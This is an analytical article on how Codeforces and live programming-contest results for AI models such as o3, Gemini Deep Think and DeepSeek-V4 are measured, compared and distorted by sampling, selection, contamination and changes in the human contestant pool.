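Across the 12 contests, o3 solved 73 of 102 problems. The table's last column counts the problems it solved even though fewer than 5% of its 1,162 programs were correct.

| Problem rating | Problems | Solved | Solved with under 5% of programs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2000 | 38 | 37 | 1 |
| 2000–2300 | 19 | 17 | 3 |
| 2400–2600 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| 2700–2900 | 11 | 8 | 2 |
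| 3000 and above | 24 | 3 | 1 |

Overall, o3 solved fewer of the problems that people find harder, as a human contestant would. But its results on individual problems followed the difficulty ratings much less closely. Only 9 of its programs were correct for one problem rated 1700. For another, rated 2000, only one program was correct, and OpenAI did not include it in the ten it submitted. A person rated 2724 would have a more than 98% chance of solving that problem. Yet about 90% of o3's programs were correct for two problems rated 2700, and it also solved one rated 3400.

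Some of the mismatch probably comes from inaccurate problem ratings. Two of the problems that o3 failed to solve are rated only 1900 and 2000, but each came last in its contest, right after a problem rated 3500, so those ratings are almost certainly too low. The 1700 and 2000 problems that o3 struggled with came early in their contests, where the easier problems normally appear, so their ratings are more believable. On those problems, o3's weaknesses do seem to differ from a person's.

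### How much sampling and selection added

If one program had been chosen at random from o3's attempts for each problem, o3 would have solved about 46 of the 102 problems on average. With ten chosen at random for each problem, it would have solved about 62. With the ten that the scoring function chose, it solved 73.

We can estimate what these differences are worth in rating points without simulating the contests again. *LiveCodeBench Pro* rates models by comparing the problems they solve with the problems' ratings, ignoring speed. A simple version of this method looks for the rating at which the expected number of solved problems equals the actual number. Applied to o3's results, it gives:

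| Programs submitted per problem | Problems solved | Estimated rating |
|---|---|---|
| One, at random | 46 | 2110 |
| Ten, at random | 62 | 2530 |
| Ten, chosen from 1,162 | 73 | 2830 |

These estimates are rough. The last has a standard error of about 70 points, even if we assume that o3's chances of solving problems follow the problem ratings. They are also not directly comparable with 2724, which reflects time and wrong submissions. But the gaps between the rows are large. With no change to the model, allowing ten attempts added around 400 points, and choosing them well added another 300.

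The scoring function sometimes found a correct program when very few were correct. For one problem rated 2300, it put a correct program first although only 6 of o3's 1,162 programs were correct. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a paper on another set of reasoning models, gives (N − k)/(k + 1) as the expected number of wrong submissions before the first correct one when k of N programs are correct and the order is random. For this problem, that is an average of 165 wrong submissions. The scoring function did less well on a problem rated 2600, where o3 succeeded on its ninth submission, and on one rated 2800, where it chose none of the seven correct programs.

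Choosing a good program to submit first also avoids penalties. Of the 73 problems o3 solved, it solved 62 with no failed submissions. Zheng and colleagues measured how much submission order can matter by comparing the best case, in which a model submits a correct program first, with the worst, in which it submits all its wrong programs first. For one model in one contest, the two ratings differed by 394 points.

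OpenAI's earlier results show the effect of selection in the official ratings. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gave the first four ratings below and explained little beyond the fact that the contests were simulated and allowed ten submissions. The others come from the 2025 paper.

| System | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
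| o1-ioi | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, full selection method | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th |

OpenAI made o1-ioi by training o1 further on programming for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. This training added 134 points to the model's Codeforces rating. Selecting which of its programs to submit added another 407. Most of that second gain came from discarding programs that failed the public tests, which anyone can run before submitting. The full method also had the model write extra test inputs, grouped programs that gave the same outputs, and ranked the groups with the help of a learned scoring function.

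The 2724 rating is for o3 combined with more than a thousand attempts per problem and a way of choosing between them. Selection is a legitimate part of solving the problems, since people also test their programs and discard bad ideas before submitting, but someone who asked o3 for one answer was not using the system OpenAI rated. A similar difference may help explain why users were disappointed with o1. In a Codeforces discussion that Qingyu started about the o3 announcement, several people said that o1 failed on problems that should have been easy at its stated rating. OpenAI had allowed o1 ten submissions and generally tested it at its highest setting for test-time compute.

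A trend line from o1 at 1673 to o3 at 2724 therefore reflects both a better model and a different way of using it. The 510-point gap between o3 and o1-ioi with full selection is a fairer comparison, because both systems chose from many programs. OpenAI's December announcement had also listed o1 at 1891 instead of 1673. Participants in Qingyu's discussion noticed this and guessed that OpenAI had used a version with more computation, but the 2025 paper went back to 1673.

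### The objection that o3 was only fast

The day after the announcement, before OpenAI had explained its method, the Codeforces user raoxj (2024) argued in *Performance Ratings vs Ratings of Solvable Problems for the Recent GPT Models* that a model could reach a 2727 performance without solving problems rated close to 2727. According to raoxj, people usually solve problems at their own level late in the contest, when a solution earns less than 60% of the problem's points. A model that solved easier problems almost instantly would earn nearly full points for them and could finish just as high.

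To test this, raoxj took eight recent contests and found the person in each whose performance was closest to 2727. raoxj then calculated how many problems a model would need to solve to match that person's score if it solved each one within the first minute and made no mistakes. To match the score of 2,492 in Codeforces Round 990, the model would have to solve the first two problems and have an 83% chance of solving the third, which was rated 2100. In the three contests for Division 1 only, the hardest problem it needed was rated between 2100 and 2400. raoxj concluded that the reasoning skill behind the rating was closer to that of a person rated 2200 to 2300. Allowing for one wrong submission per problem raised the required chances of success but did not change which problems the model had to solve.

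The calculation was sound, but its main assumption was wrong. To reduce the advantage of speed, OpenAI had given o3 the median human score for each problem it solved. OpenAI wrote that using o3's real thinking times would have produced a higher rating, if o3 had enough processors to work on all the programs at once. The problems o3 solved also contradict raoxj's guess. In the simulated contests, it solved 11 of the 35 problems rated 2700 or above. Its smallest total in the 12 contests came in Round 969, where it solved only the first three problems, rated up to 2300.

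The estimate of 2830 from solved problems alone also suggests that speed did not inflate the official rating. If it had, removing speed from the calculation should have lowered the rating, but the estimate is about 100 points higher, although the margin of error is too wide to make much of the difference. The median rule may even have lowered o3's rating. Nearly everyone in a combined round solves the easiest problems, so the median time for those is that of a middling contestant, and a person rated 2700 would normally be faster.

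The objection still holds in another form, because time limits the number of problems a person can solve as well as the points they earn for each one. Someone who spends an hour on one hard problem cannot spend that hour on another, whereas o3 could work on every problem at once and make more than a thousand attempts at each. The median rule does not correct for this because it sets the time for each problem separately. If most people who solved each of two hard problems did so in the last ten minutes, the rule would credit o3 with solving both in those ten minutes, which hardly any person could do.

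The estimate from problem ratings has the same bias. A problem's rating reflects how often people solve it during the contest, so the rating can be too high if many people never have time to attempt the problem. One commenter on raoxj's post thought that an average master-level contestant could probably perform at 2700 too, given a week for a three-hour contest. Nobody has tested that, and we can't tell from OpenAI's data how much lower o3's rating would have been if it had needed to divide its effort as people do.

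In reply to that comment, raoxj suggested giving models only a few minutes per contest and scaling their times up to the full length. This would penalize slow thinking, but a model running on more processors could still make more attempts in the same few minutes. A fairer test would also have to limit total computation, and no amount obviously corresponds to three hours of human thought.

### Where 2724 placed o3 among people

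OpenAI estimated that o3 would rank among the top 200 active contestants in the world. It reached the same estimate from ratings and from the share of problems solved, which makes the claim more convincing. It also said that the best contestants were still much stronger. They solved more than 85% of the problems in the contests they entered, compared with 72% for o3.

o3's rating was also far below those of the top competitors. The top ten in a ranking shown beside the Codeforces discussion *So it's official O3 mini reached +2k and O3 2700 ELO ratings* had ratings from 3431 to 3856. With a rating of 2724, o3 would be expected to finish ahead of the tenth-ranked person about once in 60 contests, and ahead of tourist, who ranked first, about once in 680.

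Twelve contests are also a small sample, because a single problem can greatly change the result of a contest. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that one of its models performed above 2600 in one round and below 1000 in another, where it solved nothing in eight attempts per problem. Zheng and colleagues found a difference of 1,348 points between two runs of the same model in the same Division 1 contest, because it solved one problem in the first run and none in the second. o3 is a stronger model and solved at least three problems in every contest, so it is less likely to have such extreme results. But its results depended on the type of round. It solved 57% of the problems in the four contests for Division 1 alone and 77% in the other eight.

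The simulation also did not show whether o3 could have finished within the time limit. One participant in Qingyu's discussion pointed out that OpenAI's most powerful version of o1 took about three minutes per answer, and expected o3 to be at least 40 times slower, which would use up a whole contest on the first problem. OpenAI answered that o3's attempts can run in parallel, so the total time is little more than that of the slowest attempt. That is true with enough processors, but the rating does not reflect how many are needed or what they would cost. Several people in the discussion said they would believe the result only after a live contest, where OpenAI would have to supply the processors and submit the programs before time ran out.

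## Comparing Codeforces ratings across laboratories and years

In February 2026 Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* announcement gave a Codeforces rating of 3455 for a mode in which Gemini reasons for longer. In September *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reported 3471 for a new model. Both ratings are far above o3's 2724 from December 2024, but part of the gap between any two of these ratings may come from the tests rather than the models, because each developer chose its own contests, number of attempts and rating formula.

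### The published figures

| System | Date | Rating | Problems | Programs submitted per problem | Timing and calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode | February 2022 | 1238 | 10 contests | Up to 10, selected from a far larger number | Based on finishing places |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 392 | 10 contests | Up to 10 | Average over simulated contests, with zero where it solved nothing |
| o3 | December 2024 | 2724 | 12 contests, 102 problems | Up to 10, chosen from 1,162 | Median human score; one fit to all 12 places |
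| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 2029, later 1530 | Division 2 contests, later Division 1 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | February 2026 | 3455 | 222 problems rated above 1500 | 1 | Not stated |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 3206 | 14 contests, 114 problems | Up to 10, drawn at random from 32 | Median human score; average of 14 contest ratings |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 3471 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

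Models have clearly become much better at Codeforces problems, but the measured rate of improvement depends on which models are compared. Ratings rose by an average of 44 points a month from AlphaCode to o3, but by 111 points a month from GPT-4 to o3. GPT-4's rating was 846 points below AlphaCode's, but this gap is weak evidence of which model was the better programmer, because the two were tested differently and built for different purposes. DeepMind built AlphaCode for programming contests and let it choose from a huge number of candidate programs. GPT-4 was a general model, and OpenAI's average for it included a zero for each of the simulated contests, roughly half of the total, in which it solved nothing.

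The most recent ratings are also hard to interpret. Ratings rose by 52 points a month from o3 to Deep Think, then by only 16 points in total over the next seven months. This slowdown may not be a plateau, because the last rating belongs to a different company's compact model and comes from a test that nobody outside that company can inspect.

Percentiles are also hard to compare across laboratories. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives no ratings, only the share of competitors that each model would beat, 51.6% for DeepSeek's own model and 23.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI had put GPT-4o at the 11th percentile with a rating of 808. The benchmark *LiveCodeBench Pro* later gave it a lower rating, 592, but a higher percentile, ahead of about 17% of people, presumably because the two groups compared GPT-4o with different sets of people. Wizwand's *Competitive Programming on Codeforces Rating*,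 a collection of published scores, lists a third rating, 759, alongside DeepSeek's figure of 23.6%.

### One attempt or ten

Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026) describes the problems used to calculate Deep Think's rating of 3455. Google took every Codeforces contest from April to October 2025 and kept the problems rated above 1500 by clist.by, a website that tracks programming contests. This left 222 problems, and Deep Think had a single attempt at each. OpenAI had used whole contests, including the easy problems, and allowed o3 ten submissions.

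A single attempt is the stricter rule. By the rough estimates in the previous section, o3 would have been rated about 700 points lower with one program chosen at random than with ten well-chosen ones. Judged by this difference alone, the rating gap between o3 and Deep Think understates the improvement. But one attempt can involve a great deal of computation, and Google does not report how much Deep Think reasons before it answers.

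Leaving out the easy problems has the opposite effect. A person rated 3455 would almost never fail a problem rated 1500, so such problems give almost no information about a human at that level. Models are less predictable. For example, o3 struggled with a problem rated 1700 but solved one rated 3400. A rating from a Bradley–Terry fit depends only on how many of the problems the model solved, so failing an easy problem lowers it as much as failing a hard one. Suppose 40 of the 222 problems were at the model's own level and it was certain to solve the rest. Each further failure would then lower its rating by about 17 points, and five failures on easy problems would lower it by almost 90. Chance alone would give the rating a standard error of about 55 points.

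Google may have used such a fit, but its description covers only the problems and attempts. It does not explain how Google converted solved problems into a rating, or whether solving time counted. The choice of method matters because the two methods applied to o3 in the previous section differed by about 100 points.

DeepSeek followed OpenAI more closely. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it collected 14 Division 1 contests from May to November 2025 and generated 32 programs for each of the 114 problems. It drew ten of the programs for each problem at random, ordered them randomly, and judged them against tests written by its own experts. It scored solved problems by OpenAI's median rule. DeepSeek then converted the total score for each contest into a rank and the rank into a rating, averaged the rating over all possible draws, and took the mean across the 14 contests.

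The important difference is that DeepSeek did not try to pick the best programs, whereas good selection had added about 300 points to o3's rating. If that estimate is roughly right, the improvement from o3 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro on equal terms was about 780 points, rather than the 482-point gap between the published ratings. Neither figure adjusts for the different contests.

Averaging contest ratings also causes problems when a contestant finishes near the top. Under the Codeforces formula, finishing third instead of second lowers the performance rating by at least 120 points, because two people are ahead instead of one. Finishing fourth instead of third lowers it by at least another 70. First place, like any perfect score, has no finite performance rating, so whoever calculates the average has to choose a value for a win. That choice will affect the result more often as models improve. OpenAI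 fits a single rating to all the contests, which avoids the need to choose unless the model wins every one.

### Differences within one laboratory's tests

Ratings from a single table are easier to compare because all the models faced the same problems. DeepSeek rated its own V4-Pro at 3206, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 3168 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 3052. V4-Pro's 38-point lead over GPT-5.4 corresponds to an expected score of 55%, which is too small a margin to rank the two models from 14 contests. When DeepSeek lowered V4-Pro's reasoning effort from the highest setting to the next one, its rating fell by 287 points to 2919, a larger difference than the 154 points between the highest and lowest of the three companies' models.

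Test-time compute also varied widely in the company's previous comparison. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gave nearly equal ratings to Google's Gemini 3 Pro (2708) and DeepSeek's V3.2-Speciale (2701), but Gemini wrote about 22,000 tokens, or pieces of words, while Speciale wrote about 77,000. The standard version of V3.2 wrote 42,000 tokens and was rated 2386.

Even one company's ratings may not be comparable over time. By September 2026 DeepSeek was listing V4-Pro at 3348 instead of 3206, and the smaller V4-Flash at 3289 instead of 3052. According to SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek had released V4-Pro as a preview in April and issued a final version in August, so the model itself may have improved. DeepSeek may also have changed the contests it used. Because it describes the September test only as an internal benchmark, readers can't tell how much each change contributed to V4-Pro's 142-point rise.

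### How far the settings can move a rating

Zheng and colleagues measured such effects directly by keeping the models fixed and varying the conditions. They started with 79 Codeforces contests from February to September 2025, with 571 problems, and ended with 37 complete contests and 260 problems. They needed an official solution for each problem to produce the correct outputs. They also needed a checker for problems with more than one right answer, and dropped 111 for which they could not get a reliable one.

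Codeforces does not publish its hidden tests in full, so the researchers had language models write difficult inputs, for a total of 13,691 tests. Weak tests can let a wrong program pass, which would raise a model's rating. The researchers then ran five models: DeepSeek v3.1, Qwen3 235B, MiniMax-M2, Kimi K2 and OpenAI's o4-mini.

Despite the size of the collection, each of the three experiments used only eight contests, two from each of Codeforces' four divisions.

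| Setting varied | Largest effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Order of submissions | 394 points | Qwen3 235B in one Division 2 contest |
| Division | 1,122 points | DeepSeek v3.1, Division 2 against Division 4 |
| Repeated runs | 349 points | MiniMax-M2, averages over the same eight contests |

The 394-point gap between submitting a correct program first and submitting it after all the failures is an extreme. DeepSeek v3.1 lost an average of only 17 points in the worst case when it wrote three programs per problem, and 70 when it wrote nine. The penalty grows with the number of programs because more failures can precede the success. A random order, like DeepSeek's, would fall between submitting the correct program first and submitting it last.

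The choice of division had a far larger effect. DeepSeek v3.1 averaged 2070 in Division 2 and 948 in Division 4, although Division 4 has the easiest problems. Kimi K2 fell from about 2390 in Division 1 to 1500 in Division 4. The make-up of the field probably explains these drops. In a contest of 1,000 people all rated 1000, finishing 10th gives a performance rating of about 1820, and finishing 400th gives about 1070. When hundreds of people solve every problem, a model that misses one, or is given a slow time, falls behind all of them. Zheng and colleagues give no rule for the models' solving times, so it's hard to tell how much of the drop came from missed problems.

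In Division 1, a single problem can determine a model's rating for a contest. MiniMax-M2 averaged 2054 there over two contests, with a standard deviation of 1,352. That implies individual ratings of roughly 1100 and 3010, so the average is far from both.

The same sensitivity explains much of the variation between runs. DeepSeek v3.1's average over the eight contests rose 215 points, from 1365 in its first run to 1580 in its third. Most of that rise came from the one solved problem behind the 1,348-point difference in the previous section, which adds 168 points to an eight-contest average. Kimi K2's averages varied less, staying between 1919 and 1948 in all three runs.

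Zheng and colleagues conclude that direct comparisons are meaningless without standardised reporting. Their results support this for tests with few contests, but their headline figures are the largest differences they found, and the laboratories mostly used more contests. If a model's single-contest ratings had a standard deviation of 400 points, the standard error of its average would be about 140 points over 8 contests and about 110 over 14. Errors of that size could reorder models within 100 points of each other, but they are far too small to explain the difference between o1's 1673 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 3206.

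### DeepSeek-R1's two ratings

DeepSeek first reported a rating of 2029 for its reasoning model R1. Zheng and colleagues point out that the company gave the same version a rating of 1530 in a later report. The model's weights were the same, so the 499-point difference must have come from the test.

Zheng and colleagues do not identify the cause, but it is most likely the choice of contests, because DeepSeek based the first figure on Division 2 contests and labelled the revised figure a Division 1 rating. The difference between divisions was large in Zheng and colleagues' own experiment, where DeepSeek v3.1 averaged about 1000 in its two Division 1 contests, less than half its Division 2 rating. *LiveCodeBench Pro* gave R1 a rating of 1442, closer to the revised figure.

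The revision also changes the apparent trend. By the end of 2025, DeepSeek's V3.2 had improved on R1 by 357 points if R1 is rated 2029, but by 856 points if R1 is rated 1530. A forecaster who combined one lab's first rating with another's revised rating could badly misjudge the rate of progress.

### Benchmarks with one method for every model

An outside group can avoid many of these problems by testing all the models in the same way. CodeElo, a benchmark from January 2025, submitted models' programs to Codeforces' own judge, with up to eight submissions per problem. Zheng and colleagues adopted CodeElo's method for converting a contest place into a rating, but objected that repeating the test requires access to the site. *LiveCodeBench Pro* objected to CodeElo's use of archived problems, which may have been in the models' training data.

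*LiveCodeBench Pro* takes problems from Codeforces and two major student contests, the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) and the International Collegiate Programming Contest. Its first version had 584 problems. In June 2025 the leading model was OpenAI's o4-mini-high, with a rating of 2116 when given one attempt per problem and no tools. *LiveCodeBench Pro* also cites reports of ratings above 2700 for o3 and o4-mini-high when they could run code and search the web. Tools and extra attempts may account for much of the difference.

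LiveCodeBench Pro divides its problems into easy (rated up to 2000), medium (up to 3000) and hard. In its best-known result, every model scored 0% on the hard problems. The ratings would predict this even if there were no fixed limit on the models' ability. A contestant rated 2116 has at most a 0.6% chance of solving a problem rated above 3000, and would usually solve none of a hundred such problems.

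The results on the other two tiers are more surprising. A person rated 2116 should solve about 97% of problems rated 1500 and 10% of those rated 2500. The model solved 83% of the easy tier and 53.5% of the medium one. It seems to have done worse than such a person on easy problems and better on moderately hard ones, the same flattened pattern that o3 showed.

Part of the explanation lies in the kinds of problem. Olympiad medallists labelled each one by what it mainly demands:

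- Knowledge-heavy problems need standard techniques and long, careful code. Models did well on these, probably because close versions of the code appear in their training data.
- Logic-heavy problems need a systematic derivation, for example in combinatorics. Models did well here too.
- Observation-heavy problems depend on noticing something that makes the solution short. Most models' ratings fell below 1500 on games, greedy algorithms and constructions.

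Although o4-mini-high was rated 2116 overall, it performed above grandmaster level on combinatorics and dynamic programming, in which a program builds its answer from the answers to smaller cases. Its rating was only around 1500 on interactive problems, in which the program must exchange messages with the judge. People's ratings varied less across problem types. The medallists also compared 125 failed programs by o3-mini with 125 by people of similar rating, and found that the model's failures came more often from wrong ideas and less often from coding mistakes.

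A model's rating depends on the mixture of problems as well as their difficulty. OpenAI excluded a contest because it contained an interactive problem, and Zheng and colleagues discarded problems whose many correct answers they could not check, including many construction problems. Both decisions had practical reasons, but they removed problems of types on which models were weak in 2025, which probably raised the ratings a little.

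Scores have risen quickly since. Bitdoze's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Benchmark Showdown* lists a "LiveCodeBench Elo" of 2887 for that model in February 2026. This is presumably *LiveCodeBench Pro*, because the ordinary LiveCodeBench reports the percentage of problems solved. Gemini 2.5 Pro was rated 1992 in June 2025, so Google's models gained 895 points in about eight months. The page also describes the new score as an 18% increase, but percentage increases are meaningless on a scale with an arbitrary zero.

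The 2025 finding that experts remain far ahead is out of date. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that an AI system outscored every human on the 2026 IOI problems under the contestants' time and submission limits.

Even this series has breaks. The benchmark adds new problems continuously, and users can choose which to run. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), for instance, used 166 problems from the first months of 2025 and 167 from the months that followed, reported only the easy and medium tiers, and gave an average over eight attempts instead of a rating. DeepSeek's 3052 for Gemini 3.1 Pro is 165 points above the 2887 on Bitdoze's page. Extra attempts would raise the rating, but a different set of problems might too.

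### Contamination

Codeforces publishes its problems, and people post solutions and explanations within hours of a contest, so all of this material can easily end up in training data. A model with web access can also look up answers during the test, even if they weren't in its training data.

Comparing a model's results on problems from before and after its training data ends can reveal contamination. A sharp drop at that date, among problems of equal difficulty, suggests that the model memorized some of the earlier ones. The comparison needs many problems. With 70 on each side and a model that solves about half of them, chance differences of 17 percentage points are not unusual, so contamination that adds up to about 120 rating points could go unnoticed. The developer must also publish the cut-off date. Even then, problems from just after that date may resemble older ones closely enough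 for memorization to help.

Using new problems avoids the comparison. *LiveCodeBench Pro* captures each problem during the contest, before any accepted solution or discussion appears online. This protects tests of existing models, but a model trained in 2026 may have seen solutions to a problem captured in April 2025, so the benchmark has to keep collecting new problems and testing models on them. OpenAI took a similar precaution by testing o3 on recent contests.

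Similarity searches look through the training data for text that matches the test problems. OpenAI used one as a second check on o3. A search reliably finds exact copies, but it can miss a translation, a reworded problem or a solution posted without the problem statement. It also needs access to the training data, which usually only the developer has.

A positive result does not always make a score worthless. People prepare for contests by studying past problems, and a model that has learned a technique from old solutions has learned something useful. Recalling one particular answer is different, because it does not help with the next problem.

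The available dates do not rule out contamination in the 2026 figures. Google used contests that ended four months before its announcement, and its description of the test gives no training cut-off. The contests DeepSeek used for V4 ended in November 2025, about five months before the preview. For V4.1-Flash, the company added more recent code from newly released public repositories to its training data, and people often keep their contest solutions in such repositories. If DeepSeek reused the 2025 contests to test V4.1-Flash, contamination may account for some of the rise to 3471.

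Researchers measuring a trend can keep the test comparable by using the same problems for several years, but later models then have more opportunities to have seen the answers. Replacing the problems each year removes that advantage but makes the ratings depend on the new problems and on who entered those contests.

### Changes in the human pool

The human contestants whose results set the rating scale may be changing too. In September 2024, the month OpenAI released o1-preview, Codeforces barred contestants from using AI to work out solutions, but still allowed uses such as translating a problem statement. The rule is hard to enforce because contestants compete from home, and current models can solve problems that most contestants cannot.

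People who secretly use AI in contests can lower a model's rating. Suppose a model would finish 20th, but ten people with low ratings use AI and finish ahead of it. The model comes 30th instead, and its performance rating falls by about 73 points. If the same ten people cheat in every contest, their ratings rise until they reflect AI-assisted play, and the distortion shrinks. The distortion is therefore greatest while many people are starting to cheat.

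Honest contestants also lose places to those who use AI, so their ratings fall without any decline in ability, which is deflation. Codeforces' adjustment against inflation does not prevent this, because it applies to the whole pool and does not distinguish members who used AI. Problem ratings would fall too, since more people appear to solve the problems. However, if AI-assisted contestants solve a problem early, the median human score for it rises, and under OpenAI's method so does the score a model receives.

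The contests in o3's test ended in August 2024, before any reasoning model was public, whereas Google and DeepSeek used contests from 2025. If cheating with such models became common in between, the later models faced stronger competitors, and comparing their ratings with o3's would understate their improvement. This is an inference from what contestants could do, without data on how many cheated.

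Researchers could measure drift in Codeforces ratings by keeping a copy of an open-weight model from 2024 and running it with identical settings on each quarter's new contests. The model could not have trained on those problems and would not improve, so a steady fall in its rating would show that competitors had become stronger or the problems harder. Researchers could then use the size of the fall to correct newer models' ratings.

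### What a report needs to state

Zheng and colleagues recommend fixing the contests and the submission order, and running each model several times. Two published ratings are comparable only if readers can also see where the tests differed, which requires at least the following:

- the exact model version, its reasoning effort, its tools and whether it had web access
- the names and dates of the contests, any problems left out and the end date of the training data
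- how many programs the model wrote, how many it submitted, and who or what chose and ordered them
- whether Codeforces' own tests or substitutes judged the programs
- the solving time assigned to each problem and the penalty for failed submissions
- the formula for the rating, the human contestants included, and the values used for first place and for a contest with nothing solved
- the result on every problem, with the variation between runs

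Some developers already provide much of this. *Solvita* (2026) describes the whole procedure used to rate the system of that name, including the removal of unrated contestants from the standings, and states that the result is not an official account rating. *Nemotron-Cascade* lists results contest by contest across several divisions. OpenAI provides the most detail, for o3. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* gives the number of correct programs for each problem, so a reader can compare a one-attempt estimate for o3 with the result of a system tested under Google's rule. Google and DeepSeek would have to publish their results on individual problems before anyone could do the same for the ratings of 3455 and 3471.

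## AI systems in live programming contests, 2024 to 2026

An AI system that competes live alongside human contestants in a programming contest avoids most of the flaws of simulated ratings. The organisers keep the problems secret until the start, so they cannot be in the system's training data. The developer does not choose the problems, the scoring or the time limit. The system's solving times are also real, whereas OpenAI had to give o3 the median human score for each Codeforces problem. Between 2024 and 2026, AI systems in such contests went from the middle of the field to first place.

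### How equal the conditions are

Most of the record comes from three contests. At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), school students work alone on six problems over two five-hour days. As Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues explain in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, each problem is worth 100 points, which the organisers divide among *subtasks*, such as versions of the problem with smaller inputs. Contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem and keep their best score on each subtask. At the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three students share one computer for five hours. Only complete solutions count. Total time breaks ties, and each wrong submission before a correct one adds 20 minutes to it. The Japanese website AtCoder invites about a dozen of its best competitors to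 each division of its World Tour Finals. The algorithm division has problems with exact answers, and the heuristic division has one open-ended optimisation problem.

Equal time limits don't give people and AI systems equal resources. An ICPC team can type one program at a time, while an AI system can write hundreds at once if its developer supplies enough processors. A team from NVIDIA used up to 760 GPUs at IOI 2026. It also compressed its model to write 3.7 times as fast, although this lowered the average score of a single attempt on the previous year's problems from 59.4% to 52.8%. This trade-off makes sense only for a system that can make many attempts and choose among them.

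The same submission limit can also help an AI system more than a human contestant. NVIDIA's method submits ten programs per problem, checks which subtasks they solved, and uses the results to write the next batch. On the IOI 2025 problems, one version of the system averaged 343.9 points after the first ten submissions per problem and 502.0 after all 50. The ICPC gives less feedback, because a program either passes or fails, and the same version improved only from 9.0 solved problems to 9.6 there. *ICPC-Eval* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a benchmark based on ICPC problems, reports that human ICPC teams submit an average of 1.95 programs per solved problem.

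Developers can also choose which contests to enter and which results to announce. Announcing a match in advance reduces this problem, because the public will then hear about a loss as well as a win. AtCoder did this on its official contest page, *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm*, which listed a match against OpenAI's system and offered an extra 600,000 yen to any contestant who beat it and came first.

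An AI system's full contest history is better evidence of its ability than a single result. The Japanese company Sakana AI has regularly entered its ALE-Agent in AtCoder's heuristic contests under a public account. In December 2025 the agent beat 804 people to win a four-hour contest, the first known AI win in a major contest of this kind. It made 4,773 calls to models from OpenAI and Google, and the run cost about $1,300. Sakana AI reported that the agent's rating over all its contests was 2592, which would rank it 66th among active users, much lower than the December win alone would suggest.

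### From the middle of the field to first place

OpenAI's o1-ioi competed live in IOI 2024. For each problem, it wrote at least 10,000 programs and submitted 50. It scored 213 points, which put it at the 49th percentile. About half of all contestants win a medal, so it just missed bronze. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports that 50 programs chosen at random for each problem would have scored an average of 156 points, and that with 10,000 submissions allowed per problem, the system scored 362.14, slightly above the gold threshold of about 360.

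The model had therefore written programs good enough for a gold medal, but its selection method could not pick them out within the submission limit. Its score under contest rules was 213, but 362 is a better guide to what it could do for someone with an easy and reliable way to check every answer. OpenAI later ran o3 on the same six problems, and it scored 395.64 with 50 submissions chosen from 1,024 programs per problem. o3 did not compete live, but the contest took place after its training data ended.

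OpenAI's system would have placed sixth against the 330 human contestants at the 2025 IOI. The Decoder reports that this put it at the 98th percentile, up from the 49th a year earlier. At that level, percentiles can show little further progress.

OpenAI also entered the heuristic division of the AtCoder finals that year, where programs compete for the highest score on a problem whose best possible answer is unknown. The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* reports that the model worked for ten hours without human help and lost only to Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho. His score of about 1.81 trillion points was 9.5% higher than the model's 1.65 trillion, according to GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025).

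It is unclear how much OpenAI prepared the model for this contest. heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* says it was specially adapted, but OpenAI has said that it did not train its systems for particular competitions. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) notes that OpenAI's models were not yet good enough for the algorithm division in 2025, so second place in the heuristic division overstated their general standing among the finalists.

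At the ICPC World Finals in September 2025, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, while the best human team solved 11. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* reports that GPT-5 and an unreleased experimental model both wrote programs, and the experimental model chose which to submit. GPT-5 wrote the accepted solutions to 11 problems, and the experimental model solved the last one on the ninth submission. The eight rejected submissions would add 160 penalty minutes, but the ICPC ranks teams by the number of problems solved and uses time only to break ties.

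Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think competed remotely in the same finals, starting ten minutes after the human teams. Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, report that it solved ten problems, eight of them in the first 45 minutes. Ten was enough for second place among the 139 teams. Several copies of Gemini proposed and tested solutions, and improved them after seeing one another's attempts.

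Gemini solved Problem C, which no human team solved, within half an hour. The best human team solved every other problem, including the two that Gemini missed. As with o3 on Codeforces, the problems that were hard for the system were not always hard for people.

The ICPC confirmed that Google's solutions were correct, but it did not check the system, process or model behind them. An OpenAI researcher told Willison (2025) that the company's models could compile and run their programs but had no internet access. Outsiders cannot independently check this, or how much computation OpenAI used.

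### The AtCoder finals of July 2026

OpenAI entered both divisions in 2026. The heuristic division's rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* limited some of a machine's advantages. Contestants had to wait five minutes between submissions and could not submit overnight. AtCoder decided the final ranking by running each contestant's last valid program on new inputs, so a program tuned to the visible tests could lose its lead.

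According to Understanding AI, the organisers also chose a problem they expected to favour people. OpenAI's system still won easily. Psyho guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, though he stressed how hard this was to estimate.

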